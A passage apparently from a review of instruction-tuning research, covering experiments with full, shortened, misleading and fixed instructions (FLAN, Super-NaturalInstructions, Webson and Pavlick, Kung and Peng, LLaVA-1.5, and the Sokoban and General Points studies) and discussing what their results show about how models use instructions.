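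Even a model trained on instructions can have this problem. T0, which has 11 billion parameters, scored 32.3 on the same benchmark, against 30.2 for an untuned T5 of the same size. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0's prompts were too different in style from their own definitions. (They gave both models the definition and two examples.)

### From no instruction to a full definition

Mishra and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, and varied how much of each task's guidelines it received. The table shows their averages beside those of Wang and colleagues. The two columns come from different tasks and models, so the averages can be compared only within a column.

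| Task information in training and test | Natural Instructions (BART, 140 million) | Super-NaturalInstructions (T5, 3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | not tested |
| Label | not tested | 21.2 |
| One-sentence prompt | 20 | not tested |
| Definition | 30 (with the prompt) | 45.0 |
| Definition and examples | 33 (with the prompt) | 54.3 |

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of task. In classification, BART scored 0 with no instruction, 7 with the one-sentence prompt and 50 with the definition added. The definition usually lists or explains the classes, which a model otherwise has no way to guess. When the task was to write questions, the definition raised the score only from 27 to 35, while adding examples to the prompt raised it to 53. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a question's style is easy to imitate from a few examples, but that a few examples rarely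 show where one class ends and another begins. Scores for checking whether an answer meets a requirement stayed below 10 whatever the model received.

The BART baseline has the opposite weakness to FLAN's. Its format was the same in training and test, but in the test it had no information about which task to do. The rise from 13 to 30 therefore measures the combined value of having instructions in training and in the test. Mishra and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks and found that more tasks helped only the models that received instructions. This is what the theory predicts, because a model can't learn from old tasks which new one it faces.

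Instructions also helped when the training set contained no related tasks. When the researchers removed every question-writing task from training and tested only on those tasks, the score was 6 without instructions and 17 with them. Both scores are low compared with the main experiment, where models trained directly on each task's own data averaged 66, twice the best score in the BART column.

Longer instructions did not always help. Removing the examples of wrong answers from the full guidelines raised BART's average from 32 to 35. For the larger T5, examples of wrong answers made no difference, explanations of the examples lowered the score by about 2 points, and four correct examples worked no better than two.

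Including up to 16 examples in the prompt also improved FLAN's results on every cluster, most of all on tasks with long or complicated outputs, such as turning a table of facts into sentences. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples helped the model understand the output format, which their instructions, typically one sentence long, often did not specify.

### Models that work with images

Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, repeated FLAN's comparison of three training conditions on a model that answers questions about pictures. They trained on 13 datasets and kept another 13 for testing, including four kinds of task that never appeared in training.

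All the versions did about equally well on the training datasets. On held-out datasets, the version trained with instructions did clearly better than the others, and the versions trained without instructions did no better than the original model. The theory predicts this pattern when inputs reveal the task, as many of the training inputs did here by including a question about the picture.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about language models. The language model, Flan-T5, had already gone through instruction tuning, and the researchers kept it fixed. They trained only a connecting module of 188 million parameters, which selects information from the image and passes it to Flan-T5. The results show that this module works better on new tasks if it has trained with instructions, but they don't show how a base model learns to follow instructions.

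The study also contains direct evidence of a format problem. The model trained without instructions described pictures better when given only the picture than when also given an instruction, so Dai and colleagues left the instruction out when they tested it on this task.

In *MultiInstruct*, Xu, Shen and Huang (2022) compared fine-tuning with instructions to fine-tuning with task names, using OFA, an image-and-text model with 472 million parameters. They wrote five instructions for each of 62 tasks and held out nine tasks that involve images. The table gives accuracy for some tasks and ROUGE-L for others. The columns for the untuned model and for instructions show averages over the five wordings.

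| Held-out task | Untuned | Trained with task names | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question by marking part of the image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.2 |
| Extract the text in an image | 17.6 | 36.3 | 62.4 |
| Continue a dialogue about an image | 28.7 | 25.2 | 32.9 |
| Answer questions about text in an image | 9.3 | 23.8 | 26.5 |
| Answer questions that need common sense | 0.4 | 29.0 | 31.2 |
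| Reason about sets of objects | 52.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| Judge spatial relations | 35.3 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| Judge whether an image supports a statement | 41.9 | 55.7 | 55.1 |
| Identify the type of disaster | 9.6 | 62.7 | 56.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from the instructions rather than from training on many tasks. This holds for the first two rows. For most of the others, training with task names gave nearly all of the improvement, and on the last two rows names did slightly or clearly better than the average instruction. The paper's claim that instructions did better on every task holds only for the best of the five wordings. The largest gain was on the task that requires an unusual answer format, a set of coordinates in the image. A task name may not reveal that format, and a model that answers in words scores zero however well it interprets the image.

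The choice of wording also mattered far more than it had for FLAN. On the coordinates task, the best of the five instructions scored 64.3, and the standard deviation across the five was 23 points. Training with five wordings per task instead of one raised the overall average from 42.8 to 47.8 and cut the typical variation between wordings from 25% of the average score to 10%. FLAN was nearly 300 times larger, which might explain why extra wordings helped it so little, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

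### Tasks and model sizes where FLAN did not gain

Wei and colleagues reported two limits to their method. One concerns tasks that resemble ordinary text prediction, such as choosing the right ending for an unfinished sentence. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tasks. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a word in a sentence refers to, its score fell from 68.3% to 67.3% after tuning. The researchers attributed this pattern to instructions being largely redundant when the task is the one the model was pretrained on. This fits the theory that instructions help by reducing ambiguity, since it is already clear that an unfinished sentence needs an ending. At least one task was a clear exception. On StoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a short story, the score rose from 79.5% to 92.2%.

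The same pattern appeared in a newer model. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian (2025)* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further on Macedonian text and then on Macedonian instructions. The instruction stage raised scores by 2 points on average but did not improve performance on Winogrande. The original Llama model already followed instructions, so this stage mainly adapted it to Macedonian phrasing and formats.

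The other limit is model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. On held-out tasks, instruction tuning helped the two largest models and made the other three worse. The researchers suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, leaving none for new tasks. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, still repeats this explanation.

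Later results don't support a general threshold at 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes and found steady improvement as size increased. Their version with about 770 million parameters scored 48.0, far above the 30.2 of an untuned T5 with 11 billion. OFA, with 472 million, improved on all nine tasks in the table above. (BART is weaker evidence here because Mishra and colleagues compared it with a model tuned without instructions, not with the untuned model.)

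Google later tuned smaller models as well. Google Research's *The Flan Collection* describes a larger set of training data that combines the FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions collections with new dialogue, programming and reasoning tasks. The Flan-T5 models trained on this set, one of which has 3 billion parameters, needed less further training than ordinary T5 models to learn a single new task and scored higher afterward.

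It is still unclear what went wrong in the small FLAN models. They differed from T5 in design and pretraining, and they were trained on about 40 tasks instead of hundreds, with up to 30,000 examples per dataset. Wang and colleagues found that 64 examples per task were enough and warned that many more could make a model overfit its training tasks. Such overfitting could have hurt the small FLAN models even if they had spare capacity, but none of these studies tested that directly.

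### Why the InstructGPT comparisons don't isolate the instruction

Human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 and of the models Ouyang and colleagues made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections. Neither comparison changes only the instructions, though people often cite these results as evidence for instruction tuning.

Unlike GPT-3, InstructGPT had trained on answers written by contractors, on prompts similar to those in the test, and then with reinforcement learning based on human rankings. Any of these could make its answers more appealing. The comparison with models trained on the FLAN and T0 data is even less informative about the effect of instructions, because all of the models compared had trained with instructions. They differed in their training tasks, the style of the answers and the use of reinforcement learning. Models trained mainly on academic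 datasets also had little practice with the kinds of requests that raters judged.

On the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark, the order was reversed. The 11-billion-parameter T5 that Wang and colleagues had tuned on their own tasks scored 62.0, while InstructGPT, with 16 times as many parameters, scored 52.1. Each model did better than the other on the kind of request it had been trained on. Wang and colleagues add that InstructGPT's training data might have overlapped with their test tasks, but they couldn't check because OpenAI had not released the data.

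### More recent experiments

FLAN's comparison would be harder to interpret if repeated on a current base model. Pretraining data now usually includes many instructions and answers, so even a model fine-tuned without instructions would already have been trained on them. Recent studies have mostly examined narrower questions, such as how detailed the instructions should be or which examples are worth training on.

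*Hakim* (2025) is a Farsi text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers for search and comparison. One version was trained without instructions. It could be trained in only one of the three settings, because the other two made no sense without an instruction. Removing the instructions therefore also changed the tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

*Improving Natural Language Understanding for LLMs via Large-Scale Instruction Synthesis* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2 on instructions with added guidelines, preference rules or format requirements. They then replaced each kind of detailed instruction in turn with a basic one, keeping the number of examples the same. Of the 15 scores, 13 were lower than with the full set. The largest drop was 11 points, on a legal task without the preference rules. The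 other two scores rose by 2 to 3 points, so the added detail helped overall but not on every task. Because every version still had an instruction, the experiment measures the value of added detail but doesn't test the value of the instruction itself.

Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, tested whether it pays to train on examples in which the instruction really determines the answer. For each training example, they generated four other instructions that somebody might plausibly give for the same input. They then calculated

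score = log [ p(y | z, x) / average of p(y | z′, x) ]

where z is the real instruction and z′ stands for the alternatives. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.4 with the real instruction and 0.1 on average with the others, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. A score near zero means the answer would suit the other instructions just as well. The score approximates, for a single example, the ambiguity measure I(Y;Z|X) from the theory section.

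Kadasi and colleagues used the score to choose training data for three models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters. High-scoring examples gave better results than random ones, especially when the budget allowed only a small part of the data. This supports the idea that a model learns more from instructions that resolve ambiguity, but high-scoring examples may also be better in other ways. On the more structured datasets, choosing fluent, predictable answers worked so well that the researchers added a measure of answer quality to an improved version of their score. They also tested the models on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag, where the task is usually clear from the question, so any improvement in handling ambiguous requests would hardly show up.

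## Fine-tuning with shortened, misleading or irrelevant instructions

Experiments that remove instructions measure their total effect. To find out which parts of an instruction matter, researchers have instead cut it down to a few words or replaced it with irrelevant or wrong text. Models often did almost as well as with the full instruction. How much this shows about the importance of the instruction's content depends on what else in the training data or the prompt revealed the task.

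### Irrelevant and misleading templates

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote roughly 30 templates for natural language inference. Most of them add some text to the two statements the model has to compare. One instructive template asks "Are we justified in saying that", followed by the second statement. An irrelevant one inserts a remark such as "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." Moderately misleading templates ask about a related task, such as whether the second statement paraphrases the first, and extremely misleading ones ask about an unrelated task, such as whether the text is sports news.

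The researchers fine-tuned ALBERT (235 million parameters), three sizes of T5, and T0 on labelled examples from RTE, a standard inference dataset, using one template per run. T0's instruction tuning had included no inference tasks. The smaller models trained on 4 to 256 examples and the 11-billion-parameter models on 16. GPT-3 received 16 demonstrations in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned. The table shows median accuracy in percent. T0++ is a version of T0 trained on more datasets.

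| Template | T0++ (11 billion), no examples | T0++ (11 billion), 16 examples | T0 (3 billion), 32 examples | GPT-3, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 82.3 | 83.2 | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| Irrelevant | 50.9 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 61.0 |
| Moderately misleading | 73.3 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 65.0 |
| Extremely misleading | 65.0 | 80.5 | 72.6 | 61.7 |

After 16 training examples, T0++ did about as well with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. Without examples, the same remarks left it at roughly chance level, 31 points below the instructive templates. (The five irrelevant templates varied widely, from 48% to 72%.)

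The theory predicts this difference. Every example within a run had the same template, so these runs were plain SFT with extra words, and the labels were enough to identify the task. The runs show only that a model can learn one task from examples regardless of the surrounding text, not that instructions don't matter. The smaller T0 is better evidence for the sceptical reading because, even without examples, it did no better with instructive templates than with misleading ones.

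Some results don't follow from the theory. Templates with no added text did much worse, at 75.1% for T0++ after 16 examples. Punctuation seems to be part of the reason. The irrelevant templates put the second statement in quotation marks, followed by a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, the accuracy of ALBERT and T0 dropped substantially. The marks presumably helped to show which statement was in question.

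The choice of answer words mattered more than the template. ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples was 22 points higher when "yes" meant that a statement followed from the passage and "no" meant that it didn't than when the two words were swapped. The 3-billion-parameter T0 also learned faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with yes-or-no answers than from a proper instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog".

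### What people do with the same prompts

People can do well with irrelevant instructions, contrary to what Webson and Pavlick had assumed. Webson, Loo and colleagues tested this on paid online participants in a follow-up, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). The participants saw two statements separated by a complaint about Middle English inflections. They usually judged whether the second statement followed from the first, and 79% of their answers were correct. T0++ scored 83% on these prompts and GPT-4 scored 75%. Doing well with an irrelevant prompt is therefore no sign that a model fails to understand instructions, since people do it too, at least when the input suggests an obvious task.

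To test misleading prompts, the researchers chose examples for which the literal question and the inference task had opposite answers. People mostly answered the literal question, while T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do the inference task anyway. GPT-4 was closer to people but inconsistent. For instance, when asked whether two statements had the same meaning, it did the inference task every time.

A small pilot with students suggests that feedback can also override an instruction for people. One participant was asked whether the second statement paraphrased the first, but the feedback scored the answers as inference. The participant soon switched to inference and later described the change quite accurately. The labels gave the fine-tuned models in the original study similar feedback, so it seems less strange that the template had little effect on them.

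### Only the allowed answers

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied training on many tasks, where the instruction varies from one example to the next. They used Wang and colleagues' Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark and a T5 model with 770 million parameters. For classification tasks, they cut each task definition down to the list of allowed answers. For example, a long explanation of how to find the implausible sentence in a story became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-form answers, they deleted the definition.

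Models trained and tested with these stubs scored almost the same as models with full definitions, whether they had 10 or 800 training examples per task. Kung and Peng repeated the comparison with other models, including LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Classification scores are percentages of exact matches, and free-form scores are ROUGE-L.

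| Model (parameters) | Tasks | Full instruction | Reduced instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (7 billion), tuned on the benchmark | Classification | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| LLaMA (7 billion), tuned on the benchmark | Free-form | 48.8 | 45.8 |
| T0 (3 billion), on T0's own tasks | All | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Alpaca (7 billion), not tuned on the benchmark | Classification | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Alpaca (7 billion), not tuned on the benchmark | Free-form | 44.4 | 34.8 |

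The benchmark prompts also contained one or two correct demonstrations. These examples still showed what a free-form task required when it had no definition, and they showed how to use the labels when a prompt listed them. Alpaca, which lost almost 10 points on free-form tasks, may have depended more on definitions because it had been tuned on written instructions.

In a second experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definition but trained models on prompts whose one demonstration gave a wrong answer of the right kind. With up to 50 training examples per task, these models did nearly as well as models trained with correct demonstrations, and with 200 or more they did slightly worse. But when the test prompts contained wrong demonstrations, scores fell for all models. The drop was largest on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where a wrong example is especially confusing. The models were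 therefore using the demonstrations in the test prompts, whether they had trained on correct or wrong ones.

Each experiment damaged one source of information about the task and left another intact. One would expect small losses if a definition and a good example give the model much the same information.

### A baseline that guesses

Kung and Peng calculated that picking at random from the allowed labels for each classification task gives 42.6% accuracy. The untuned T5 gets 12.8%, mainly because only 27% of its answers are allowed labels. After tuning on a single example from each training task, 97% of its answers are allowed labels and 43% are correct. This 30-point improvement is no more than the model would gain by guessing among the allowed labels. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rises to 52%, about 9 points better than guessing.

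A model that can do a task may also score poorly because it doesn't phrase its answers as the benchmark requires. This explains much of T0's apparent failure on new tasks in this benchmark, where its overall score of 32.3 barely beat that of an untuned T5. Kung and Peng found that only 65% of T0's classification answers were allowed labels. When they forced it to choose from the list of labels, its classification accuracy rose from 34% to 51% and its overall score rose to 40.7.

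### Which deletions cost most

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) labelled every sentence or phrase in the definitions of the same benchmark's English tasks by what it described, such as the input, the output, the list of labels or what each label means. Then they deleted one kind of content from all the definitions, retrained the model and tested it on held-out tasks with the same deletion. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. Every prompt also contained two demonstrations.

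| Definition in training and test | Share of text kept | Classification | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 67% | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Without secondary details | 56% | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Without explanations of the labels | 89% | 61.3 | 37.0 |
| Without the list of labels | 92% | 60.5 | 36.1 |
| Without either | 80% | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| Full, with the words shuffled | 100% | 64.1 | 37.3 |
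| None | 0% | 55.6 | 36.0 |

Information about the labels makes up a fifth of the definition text, and deleting it did as much damage as deleting the whole definition. Deleting the descriptions of the input, which make up a third of the text, did far less damage. Yin and colleagues conclude that these descriptions are unnecessary. That conclusion fits the free-form tasks and the smaller models better than it fits this model, which lost 6 points on classification without them.

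Some held-out tasks used labels that had occurred in training, and others used new ones. For new labels, deleting the list of labels lowered performance by 16 points, and deleting the explanations of what they meant lowered it by 6. The results for familiar labels are more informative. Deleting the list made no difference, but deleting the explanations lowered performance by 13 points. A model that has often answered "yes" or "no" doesn't need those options listed, but it still needs an explanation of what "yes" means in the current task, which is more than information about format.

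Deleting label information didn't change the definitions of free-form tasks, which contain no labels, yet scores on these tasks fell by nearly 6 points. Perhaps definitions became so much less useful in training that the model largely stopped using them, even where they were intact. This explanation would fit the theory, but Yin and colleagues didn't test it.

Larger models benefited more from the definitions. Adding a full definition to the two demonstrations raised the overall score by 1.5 points for BART, 4 for a T5 with 770 million parameters and 9 for a T5 with 3 billion. Model size may partly explain why Kung and Peng, who mainly used the 770-million-parameter T5, found that so little was lost. It can't be the whole explanation, because their LLaMA model was larger than any of these and lost only about 3 points.

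After training, the researchers also shortened definitions by deleting one phrase at a time, keeping each deletion only if the score did not fall. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this left 41% of the text and raised the score from 50.3 to 53.1 on examples not used to choose the deletions. The shortened definitions were often ungrammatical and could lose even the task's main verb. These results show that a short definition can be enough and that the full one contains a lot of repetition or distraction. But the procedure needs 100 examples with known answers for each task, which someone writing a request for a new task won't have.

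### Is format a kind of ambiguity?

Kung and Peng conclude that the gains from instruction tuning may come from "superficial patterns, such as the output space and format". If so, instructions mainly teach a model which answers are allowed and what they should look like. The evidence for this is strong for classification with small models, where knowing the allowed answers accounts for most of the measured improvement and much of the remaining text can be removed without a large drop in performance.

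That is consistent with the idea that instructions help by reducing ambiguity, because the input alone may not show which answers are allowed. Suppose that two sentences might call for any of four pairs of labels (yes/no, true/false, 1/2 or A/B), with all eight answers equally likely. The uncertainty is 3 bits. Listing the two allowed labels removes 2 bits and raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2. The rest of the instruction can remove at most the last bit, and it removes nothing if the sentences already make the task clear. On a standard classification task, the label list is therefore bound to seem like the part that matters, because little else is uncertain.

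A model also has to read some of the prompt to use a list of labels. The held-out tasks often had labels that the model had not seen in training, so a model that nearly always gave an allowed answer must have learned to find the labels in the prompt.

Whether instructions do more than this is a question for tests in which format gives nothing away. Webson and Pavlick came close, because they only compared the probabilities of the two answer words, so a model could not lose points for answering in the wrong form. T0++ still did 31 points better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones before it had any examples. Some of that gap may be due to confusion caused by the odd remarks. But together with the 13 points that models lost when familiar labels went unexplained, it is good evidence that the content of an instruction can matter apart from the answer format. (AmbiBench, covered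 in "Tests that vary how much the instruction says", was designed to be free of format cues.)

### One sentence about answer length

A request can also leave the format of the answer unclear. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, which introduced LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Developers of such models wanted to train on both academic datasets with answers of a word or two and conversations with long, natural replies, but combining them caused problems. For example, when asked "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail", the earlier model InstructBLIP replied "yes".

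The researchers blamed prompts such as "Q: … A: …", which don't indicate how long the answer should be. The same kind of question then has a short answer in one dataset and a long one in another, and the model may learn to answer briefly everywhere. In both training and testing, they added the sentence "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to the short-answer questions, so it appeared whenever a short answer was wanted and was absent from the conversations. According to the theory, this kind of variation teaches a model to use an instruction.

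The table shows the first steps in developing a 7-billion-parameter model. GQA tests short answers, MME tests perception with yes-or-no questions, and MM-Vet tests open conversation.

| Training data | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | not reported | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Short-answer questions added | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| Sentence on answer length added | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |

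The sentence raised the MME score by 127 points, about a tenth, after the short-answer data had already raised it by 387. It made almost no difference on GQA, and the score fell slightly on MM-Vet, where one would expect fixing overly short answers to help. The evidence that the sentence resolved the conflict is therefore limited to the MME gain and sample conversations, in which the finished model answers "Yellow" when asked for a single word and writes a full paragraph when asked to explain in detail.

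The samples don't isolate the effect of the prompts, because InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 also differed in other ways. InstructBLIP's developers kept the language model fixed during training, which Liu and colleagues name as a second cause of the problem. The finished LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on much more data than the version in the table's last row.

The language model inside LLaVA-1.5 had gone through instruction tuning, and it already obeyed the sentence before it had trained on any visual instructions. So the sentence probably stopped the short-answer data from changing how the model replied to everything else, rather than teaching it what "a single word or phrase" means. The finished model could also follow format instructions it had not trained on. When told to reply "Unanswerable" if an image didn't contain enough information, it did so for 68% of the unanswerable questions in one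 test set, compared with 11% without that instruction.

### Repeats on newer models

No one appears to have closely repeated the training experiments described here on base models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) used Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They damaged the instructions in about 123,000 training examples by deleting, shuffling, replacing or inserting words, or by adding spelling mistakes. With every instruction damaged, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.6% on MMLU's exam questions, against 78.1% with clean instructions. Results on a reasoning test and on school mathematics were also within half a point of those with clean instructions.

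Most of the damaged instructions were still intelligible, since the changes usually affected a quarter of the words. In a harsher experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every instruction. The model scored 62.3% on the reasoning test, slightly better than the 60.9% it scored with clean instructions, but the base model had scored 65.8% without any tuning. Since instruction tuning did not improve the score, this test can hardly show which part of an instruction makes tuning effective. The test prompts also included worked examples, so the task was clear anyway.

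Later image studies address other questions. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data but changes only the conversations, so it doesn't retest the effect of the sentence about answer length.

*Spurious Prompts* (2026) tested four models that were already trained and found that prompts unrelated to the task scored about as well as prompts written by PromptWizard, an automatic prompt optimiser. This extends the earlier result on irrelevant templates, but it may not hold for requests whose task is unclear. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) suggests that instruction tuning doesn't even teach format thoroughly. Tuned models were more accurate than their base versions in 9 of 10 comparisons, but less sensitive to how the answer options were labelled in only 5. They also frequently gave answers outside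 the set that the prompt allowed.

The finding on misleading instructions has the clearest modern counterpart. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tested whether models would choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or double the result of a calculation when told to. Models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters nearly always gave the normal answer anyway, much as T0++ and Flan-T5 had kept doing natural language inference despite misleading instructions. Larger models complied more often.

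## Fine-tuning with one fixed instruction or with many

The theory leaves open whether a model that can already follow instructions keeps that ability after fine-tuning with a single fixed instruction. The best evidence comes from a dispute about whether SFT teaches models anything beyond their training examples.

### The claim that SFT memorises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules appear in the prompt. One is General Points, a card game in which the model has to combine four card values into a formula that equals 24. J, Q and K all counted as 10 in the training prompts, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. The other is street navigation, in which the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to answer with turns such as "left" and "right".

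The researchers started both methods from the same version of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and gave them equal computation. With the new card values, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

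Both tasks kept a single rule throughout training, so the SFT models may have learned the task well enough and stopped using the part of the prompt that never changed.

### Sokoban with renamed actions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They used General Points again and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 positions from small one-box Sokoban puzzles, each paired with a correct move. Every training prompt named the same four actions: Up, Down, Left and Right.

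The test prompts renamed the actions but did not change the puzzles. One version used the letters A to D, another the numbers 1 to 4, and a third an arbitrary mixture (*, &, 1 and M). Each prompt stated which name meant which direction.

For comparison, the researchers trained models on varied prompts by replacing the action names in each training example with four random words and listing their meanings in the prompt. Without that list, a model could work out the right direction but not the right word for it. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that the Qwen models solved.

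| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Varied prompts | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| Fixed prompts, with reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| Varied prompts, with reasoning | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 0 |

The zeros in the top row could mean that the unfamiliar prompt left the model unable to play, or that the model played as well as ever but answered in the old words. The "fake" environment in the last column distinguishes these possibilities. Its prompt instructs the model to answer with numbers, but its scoring accepts only Up, Down, Left and Right, so a model that follows the prompt scores zero.

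The model trained on fixed prompts solved 93% of the puzzles in the fake environment, almost as many as with the original prompt. It could still read the board and find the right moves, but the new list of names had almost no effect on its answers, which means it was ignoring the instruction. The model trained on varied prompts scored zero in the fake environment because it followed the prompt and answered in numbers. Llama's results with fixed-prompt training were very similar, at 92% with the original names, zero with all three sets of new names and 90% in the fake environment.

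Lin and colleagues call their explanation the frozen-prompt hypothesis. When the instruction never changes, the model learns to connect the changing part of the input, here the board, directly to the training answers and to ignore the rest of the prompt.

### An ability that models lose

Early in training, most of the models' answers to the numerical prompts were permitted numbers, but this share then fell rapidly. So in this case, training with a fixed instruction weakened the models' existing ability to follow other instructions.

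In a further experiment that supports this, Lin and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and added a penalty for moving the model's weights away from their original values. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of the renamed puzzles and none in the fake environment. But it learned the task less well, solving 77% of the puzzles with the original names, compared with 92% without the penalty. Varying the prompts worked much better because it did not limit learning in the same way.

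Training on written reasoning also helped, even with fixed prompts. The Qwen model trained this way solved 73% of the puzzles with letters and 80% with numbers, but only 22% with mixed symbols. Reasoning may help because it often refers back to the list of actions before choosing one, but the researchers didn't test this. Combining reasoning with varied prompts gave the best results.

Varied prompts did not make the models better at Sokoban itself. On larger puzzles with two boxes, Qwen solved 19% after training with fixed prompts and 9% after training with varied ones, when neither version had trained on reasoning. The test was also narrow, since every new instruction was another list of four action names. It shows that a model can learn to use a line of the prompt that varies in training, but not whether the same model would follow a different kind of instruction any better.

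### General Points and the card values above 10

In General Points, the fixed prompts always gave J, Q and K the value 10. The varied prompts gave them several values, such as 8 for all three or 7, 8 and 9 respectively, but never more than 10. The fake environment stated a new rule but scored answers by the old one. The table shows success rates in percent. The column for cards 14 to 19 shows results on number cards that never appeared in training.

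| Model and training | All 10 | All 5 | All 7 | All 12 | 11, 12, 13 | Cards 14 to 19 | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed prompts | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 68 |
| Llama, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 72 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen, fixed prompts | 61 | 23 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen, varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 70 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen, fixed prompts, with reasoning | 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 86 | 80 | 0 |
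| Qwen, varied prompts, with reasoning | 96 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 0 |

Llama shows the same pattern as in Sokoban. After fine-tuning with fixed prompts, it kept counting the face cards as 10 even when the prompt gave them other values. Qwen is an exception to the hypothesis, because it had some success with the new values and almost none in the fake environment. Even so, varied prompts roughly tripled its score when the face cards counted as 5 or 7.

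Training on varied prompts alone hardly helped when the face cards counted as 11, 12 or 13. The models also failed on number cards from 14 to 19, where the rule had not changed, so the main obstacle was probably arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. The clearest evidence comes from Llama, which no longer applied the old rule after training on varied prompts (it scored zero in the fake environment) but still solved only 6% of the games with 11, 12 and 13. Training on reasoning removed most of the difficulty, and Qwen then reached 86% even with fixed prompts.

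This matters for the dispute because Chu and colleagues used the values 11, 12 and 13. Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts resolve the failures reported in the earlier study, but on that study's own card test, varied prompts raised Qwen's score by only one point. That test changed the instruction and made the arithmetic harder at the same time. A fixed prompt is a more natural explanation for the drop to 1.3% in navigation, where a model that keeps answering "north" can't be right if the only valid answers are turns. Lin and colleagues didn't repeat the navigation task.

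### Whether reinforcement learning avoids the problem

In Sokoban, Qwen still used the new action names fairly often after reinforcement learning, but much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage over SFT may come from reasoning before answering. The reinforcement learning run started from a model that had briefly trained on written reasoning. The closest SFT model, trained on reasoning with fixed prompts, did slightly worse than the reinforcement learning model with letters, better with numbers and much worse with mixed symbols. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning.

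The amount of data can also differ between the methods. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. SFT did worse than reinforcement learning when it had one correct solution per problem, but about as well when it had as many solutions as reinforcement learning had generated, about 138,000 including wrong ones. This experiment tested transfer between subjects and provides little evidence about instructions, but it is another reason not to treat memorisation as a fixed property of SFT.

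Models trained by reinforcement learning with a single prompt format can also fail when the format changes. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained small models to do household tasks in a text game. After training, two Flan-T5 models succeeded more than 90% of the time with the training format, up from at most 45%. Their success rate dropped considerably when the prompt gave the same information in a different order, between XML-style tags or as ordinary prose. These changes left the task the same, whereas the Sokoban models failed to respond to a change in meaning.

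### Sensitivity to paraphrases

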